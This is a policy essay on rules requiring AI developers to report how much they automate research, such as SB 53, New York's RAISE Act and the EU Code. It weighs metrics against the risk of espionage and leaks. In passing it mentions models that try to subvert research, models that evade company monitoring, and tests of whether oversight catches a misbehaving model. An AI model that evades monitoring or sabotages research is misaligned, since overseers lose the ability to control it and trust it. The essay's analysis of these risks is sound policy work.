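A company may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A reader who can compare versions may learn something from the differences, as the two editions of the Smyth Report showed.

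SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages that risk, and whether it follows its own framework, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than a year of AI use by two median OpenAI researchers would cost at October's rate and list prices. The earlier odds calculation gave a formal report a factor of 20, on the assumption that companies seldom lie when they face a penalty. An automation figure filed under SB 53 deserves a lower factor, because the fine is small and the ban may not cover figures not directly connected with catastrophic risk. The prospect of losing the regulator's trust probably deters companies more than the fine does.

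SB 53 may also miss many important models. Its threshold of 10^26 operations counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less. The law therefore does not appear to require the company to summarise the risks of using those models internally, although its largest models may well exceed the threshold. California's Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027 to recommend whether to change the law's definition of a frontier model.

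New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The act borrows most of SB 53's language, including the quarterly summaries, which companies must send to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A company that breaks the law repeatedly can be fined up to $3 million per violation. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York might be able to require figures on automated research without passing another law.

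The wording of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* protects the summaries a little less than California's does. California's office must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access, while New York's must take "all reasonable precautions". New York's office may also send the summaries to any other government body, and it does not have to consider national security when doing so.

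New York's exemption from public-records requests may contain a drafting error. It covers reports on internal use made under section 1421 of the law, but the requirement to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption to cover the summaries, as the legislature intended. Until one does, a newspaper could argue that it is entitled to them.

The European Union's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose models can sign, comes closer to covering automation directly. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, a signatory's report on a model must describe the model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The code does not specify any figures either.

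The US federal government has no equivalent reporting rule. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so it is unclear whether officials also ask how companies use these models in research.

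| Rule | Who reads the result | What it would show about automated research |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: published framework | Anyone | Methods for managing risk, but little status information |
| SB 53: quarterly summary | California's Office of Emergency Services | Status information, if the risk assessment contains any |
| RAISE Act: quarterly summary | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and any agency it chooses | The same |
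| EU Code: model report | The EU's AI Office | Status information, and some method if the description of use is detailed |
| US voluntary framework | The federal government | What a model can do, which officials can test for themselves |

None of these rules requires a company to disclose a training recipe. The published frameworks must describe how a company protects the weights of unreleased models from theft, and those methods would interest a thief. The company can keep the description general or redact part of it.

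California may soon ask for more. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies and wider incident reporting. A November 18 press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

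### Fourteen possible measures

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and rates how sensitive each would be to share. A legislature that wanted figures on automation could choose from these metrics.

| Metric | Sensitivity | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on tests of research skills | Low | Little, since companies with good results advertise them |
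| 2. AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Low to moderate | Results that undercut marketing or alarm the public |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches a model told to misbehave | Low to moderate | Ways to get past the oversight, if the results are detailed |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Low to moderate | Results that reflect badly on products |
| 5. Yearly improvement in computing efficiency | Low to moderate | How far behind a lagging company is |
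| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Low | Little, since the answers are subjective |
| 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | High | Strategy and internal decision-making |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Low to moderate | Working methods, and priorities if the categories are narrow |
| 9. Defects in AI-generated work | Moderate to high | Poor oversight |
| 10. Incidents in which AI tried to subvert research | Moderate to high | Specific vulnerabilities |
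| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Research strategy and salaries |
| 12. How the company divides its computing power | High | Resources and research productivity compared with rivals' |
| 13. Computing's share of research spending | Moderate | The basic structure of the budget |
| 14. What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Security practices and their weak points |

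These ratings reflect both how much a disclosure could embarrass the company and how useful it would be to a rival. Chan and colleagues rate metrics 2, 4 and 9 as they do because bad results would worry customers or the public, but a foreign intelligence service gains little from a company's embarrassment. The ratings also mostly leave out how much of the information has already leaked, so they overstate the added exposure from disclosing a figure that rivals can already estimate.

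For confidential reporting to governments, the paper suggests starting with metrics 7, 10, 12 and 13, which include the only two it rates as highly sensitive. Companies tend to publish the harmless figures anyway, so a regulator learns most by asking for the ones they keep to themselves. A spy in the regulator's office would also learn the most from those figures.

### Staff surveys and computing efficiency

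In a staff survey, researchers would report how much faster they work with AI, how many hours it saves them and whether it could replace a newly hired junior colleague. Companies have already published much of this. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that its Mythos Preview model made its staff four times as productive on average, and OpenAI has published survey answers too. A researcher who changes employers can also describe how useful the old company's agents were, though only from experience in one or two teams.

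In a required survey, everyone would answer the same questions at regular intervals, so the answers would be easier to compare than scattered remarks. The results still wouldn't be very precise. If 100 randomly chosen researchers answered and half of them thought AI could replace a junior colleague, the standard error would be 5 percentage points, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100). The result would then have to change by about 14 points between surveys before chance became an unlikely explanation.

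The survey would add little credibility either. A regulator can punish a company for misreporting its staff's answers, but it can't punish the staff for overestimating their speed. Chan and colleagues note that people may exaggerate a new tool's benefits at first and understate them after getting used to it.

A breakdown by team would be the most useful part for a rival. If pretraining staff reported much larger gains than everyone else, a competitor might give its own pretraining team more agents. But it could learn almost as much by letting each of its teams try the agents for a month, so the low rating seems right.

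Computing efficiency is the metric most likely to reveal more than its rating suggests. It measures how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. Outsiders already estimate this for the whole field from published models and benchmark results, producing figures such as the computing power needed halving every eight months. Their estimates for a single company are much worse, because in 2024 many developers stopped disclosing how much computing power they use for pretraining.

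A company's own efficiency figure would let rivals fill in that gap. Suppose outsiders infer from benchmarks that matching a company's latest model with last year's methods would take 12 times last year's computing power. If the company reports that its methods became four times as efficient, they can divide 12 by 4 and conclude that it used about three times as much physical computing power. Chan and colleagues rate the efficiency figure as low to moderate in sensitivity, but here it would reveal how fast the company is scaling up, which the company had stopped disclosing.

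A government short of chips might see from the figure that a leading company is improving mainly through better methods, and decide to fund researchers and espionage rather than fight for more hardware. But it could easily overestimate how much those methods would help it, since some methods help more at larger scale. In one comparison that Chan and colleagues cite, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A country with small clusters might copy the methods and gain much less than the company did.

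### Headcount and high-stakes decisions

Anyone can use LinkedIn to estimate how many researchers a company employs, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, and the press reports when well-known ones leave. Recruiters and recent recruits know more. A report that gave only the total would therefore hardly change what a rival did. It would be slightly more precise than a LinkedIn estimate, because some people have no profile or an old one, and slightly more credible, because the number would come from personnel records.

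The full metric would also divide researchers by team and seniority and show how their performance varies, using measures such as salaries, completed goals and the computing budget each person controls. LinkedIn doesn't show who has the largest computing budgets. Even without names, a breakdown could reveal that a company's progress in one field depends on a very small team. A competitor would then know where a few job offers might do the most damage, and a foreign intelligence service would know which employees are worth months of cultivation. The moderate-to-high rating fits the breakdown but is too high for the total.

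Headcount is also a poor guide to automation. Chan and colleagues explain that human work becomes more valuable while it is the bottleneck, so headcount could stay high or even rise until AI can do the last tasks that need people, such as setting the direction of research. A rival that took a steady headcount as a sign that automation had stalled could be badly mistaken.

For metric 7, staff would report how AI had contributed to decisions such as starting a large training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. For example, they would state whether AI proposed the options, whether people adopted its recommendation largely unchanged and how they oversaw it. Little of this is public. OpenAI's researchers have said that an agent helped to generate key ideas for one model's pretraining, but that doesn't show who decided to fund the training run. The people who know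 are mostly executives and their closest colleagues, so hiring away an ordinary engineer wouldn't reveal much. A spy would need a source in that small group, access to its messages or a recorder where it meets.

A report would therefore supply most of what a foreign reader knew about the subject, and it could affect that reader's decisions. A competitor whose staff still made every decision about allocating computing power might hand some of those decisions to AI to keep up. A government that had been waiting for a sign to act might treat the news that AI was directing research as that sign. A foreign intelligence service that learned that managers usually accept a model's recommendations would have a reason to tamper with the model, because that could steer the company without persuading anyone in it.

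The timing of the surveys could reveal as much as the answers. Chan and colleagues suggest running one each time a company makes a decision of this kind, perhaps as part of approving a training run. If the company forwarded every survey to a regulator, someone who saw only the dates could work out when it had started its large runs. A quarterly summary of all the decisions would avoid this, but the regulator would then hear about a dangerous decision up to three months late.

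### Ways to reveal less

Charnock and colleagues think developers can largely manage the risks of disclosure by publishing general summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outside evaluators. For instance, a company could state that it uses its models to write code and generate training data, without describing its training pipeline. This protects its methods well, but the public can't tell whether the company's agents just help with code or run the whole pipeline.

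Charnock and colleagues also suggest "normalised" figures for computing power. A company might set last year's use of AI in its own research at 100 and report this year's as 250. Readers would see that internal use had risen to two and a half times last year's level, but not how many chips the company had. For a rival deciding whether to speed up, the growth may matter more than the level. They warn that competitors who noticed such a shift might start to race, and they recommend keeping figures like that confidential. Near the end of the paper, however, they call the effect of transparency on racing minimal, which is hard to reconcile with the warning.

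Publishing figures late hides little from rivals when progress is steady. On research tasks of two to four hours, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose by an average of 3.3 points a month between March and October 2026. If the company had published every figure three months late, the latest public figure would have been about 10 points too low, and anyone who assumed a steady trend could have added the 10 points back. A delay would hide a sudden change from rivals, but journalists, outside researchers and most legislators would have to wait just as long to learn of it. Regulators could still see it immediately in a confidential version.

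Chan and colleagues favour industry-wide totals for the most sensitive metrics. These hide individual companies' figures from the public, but companies can still use them to learn about one another. Suppose agents complete 40% of research tasks at one company, 50% at a second and 90% at a third, and a regulator publishes the average, 60%. The first company can subtract its own figure and learn that the other two average 70%, since (180 − 40)/2 = 70. If a recent recruit has told it the second company's figure, it can work out the third exactly. If the average covered only two companies, each could work out the other's figure without any further information.

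The average also hides the highest figure, which the public most needs to know because it comes from the company whose automation ought to cause concern. A reader who sees an average of 60% can't tell that one company has reached 90%. Publishing the highest figure without naming the company would solve this, but most people in the industry could guess the name.

A confidential channel gives the regulator the full information. Charnock and colleagues recommend the encrypted file transfers and non-disclosure agreements that auditors already use in other industries, and note that companies may be more candid when nothing they say will become public. Citing METR, they also warn that pressure to publish can discourage a company from examining its own practices closely, because it would have to disclose what it found. Confidentiality weakens this disincentive but doesn't remove it, because a regulator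 can still act on bad findings.

But each confidential recipient is another place from which the information can leak. In the earlier calculation based on Dean's staff numbers, each person with access had a 1% chance of secretly working for a foreign state, and 20 officials read a confidential report. If California, New York and the EU all received the same figure, 60 officials would read it.

| Employees who know the figure | State already has it | After one regulator receives it | After three regulators receive it |
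|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 87% | 89% | 93% |
| 30 | 26% | 39% | 60% |

For a closely held figure, such as how often managers follow an AI system's advice on computing budgets, three filings would more than double the chance of a leak. The calculation leaves out hacking, and a regulator's database would give hackers another target. Fewer additional people would see the files if a single office received them and shared only its findings with the others. The number would be smaller still if auditors inspected the records inside the company and sent the state only their conclusions, but the state would then depend on the auditors' judgement.

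Confidential reports are also hard to check, because nobody outside the channel can compare them with other evidence. Charnock and colleagues concede that a company could understate its automation if no outsider has access to its models and systems. They point to METR's 2026 examination of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This kind of access makes a report more credible to everyone who reads the evaluator's findings, including foreign governments if the findings are public.

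For companies that want to start with the safest items, Charnock and colleagues pick out four disclosures that they think bring large benefits at little risk:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors its models for, and how it would respond
- broadly how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones
- what safety measures apply to internal models
- what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

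Two of these are riskier than the paper suggests. Rivals can test a company's public models but not its internal ones, so an official statement that the internal models are much stronger would be new to most of them. Anthropic's charts drew attention in China for this reason. The share of changes that people review roughly measures automation if companies stop reviewing work they trust their agents to do. If that share fell from 95% to 40%, a rival could infer that the company now relied on its agents for work it used to check. The other two items mostly concern safety. They wouldn't help anyone build a better model, and they wouldn't help anyone evade the company's monitoring if it were described only in general terms.

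The timing of reports can also leak information. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its internal models changes significantly. The second condition gets urgent news to the regulator quickly. If the reports were public, however, an early one would reveal that a significant change had occurred, even if its contents were redacted.

### The security objection from industry

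Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to SB 53 partly on security grounds. In a joint letter quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, they called quarterly reports on internal use unnecessary and said the Office of Emergency Services would need to protect the reports from criminals and foreign adversaries. "Without ironclad safeguards," they wrote, the requirements "could unintentionally make us less safe." They also argued that letting companies redact secrets and justify the redactions protects those secrets less well than never requiring companies to report them.

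Their concern is reasonable. A useful assessment of internal risk might describe how a model evaded the company's monitoring, and someone planning to sabotage the company would want to read it. The Legislature exempted the summaries from public-records requests, reasoning that such information could threaten public safety. The groups did not mention that the summaries would also put several companies' weaknesses in one office, so a spy there would not need a source in each company.

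The letter is weaker on the details. It cites the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) as a warning against this level of disclosure. Newsom commissioned that report from a group of experts after he vetoed an earlier AI bill. But in the passage the letter quotes, the experts recommend care with "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities" and accept that companies can publish general details of risks without undermining security. Submitting a confidential summary is very different from publishing a vulnerability. The experts saw little risk in disclosure to government, provided the government has good information security. SB 53 partly meets that condition by limiting access to people who need to know, but it sets no technical standard for storing the files.

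The trade groups also didn't discuss what foreign adversaries could already learn from the companies. A quarterly summary of some of a developer's internal messages adds little for an intelligence service that can already read them. The groups' objection is much stronger if the service can't, because the regulator's office could then become the easier target. The letter would have been more persuasive if it had argued that the companies were more secure than the state.

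Anthropic, which would have to file the summaries, supported SB 53. It told the committee that the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed, and listed the confidential summaries among the bill's requirements without objecting to them. It also worried that, without a law, competition would give companies a growing incentive to disclose less. Its support is useful evidence because it would bear part of the risk, although it also stood to gain from a rule that bound its less open competitors. But that support covered summaries of risk assessments, and doesn't show that Anthropic would agree to report metric 7 or 12. A year later, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI had sped up its research.

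### Publishing almost everything

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, also registered its support for SB 53, but it eventually wants much more disclosure. Its plan *AI 2040* would make nearly all AI research public, including the algorithmic innovations that companies now guard most closely. Under the definitions used here, the marginal exposure from such a policy would be enormous, because every rival could read about current methods in more detail than Ding could have supplied from his notes.

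The plan's supporters see this as an advantage. Once a training recipe is public, spies don't need to steal it, and a company can't use it to build a secret lead. Outside researchers could check whether a new technique was dangerous before several companies adopted it. Legislators would no longer have to choose between confidential reports they may never see and public summaries that omit the important parts. If governments race because they fear a rival's hidden progress, less secrecy might also reduce that fear.

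The plan has to rely on something other than secrecy to stop a reckless developer from using what it reads. Controls on computing power are the obvious candidate, since a developer that knows a method still needs the chips to run it. But published improvements would steadily weaken those controls. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need an eighth as many in two years, or about 1.25 × 10^25, and inspectors would have to find and watch much smaller clusters. The same would happen if companies kept their methods secret, but more slowly outside the leading laboratories.

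Openness could also slow research, as Kokotajlo's critic suggested in 2025, because a company gains less from an expensive discovery that it must give away. Slower research would make the inspectors' job easier. Nobody knows how much research would slow, and a company that expected to profit from selling access to its models, rather than from its secrets, might not slow down at all.

The hardest problem is a government that joins the agreement and cheats. It could build on everyone else's published research while hiding its own. Inspectors can count chips from power use and building records, but they have no comparable way to find an idea that a few researchers have decided not to publish.
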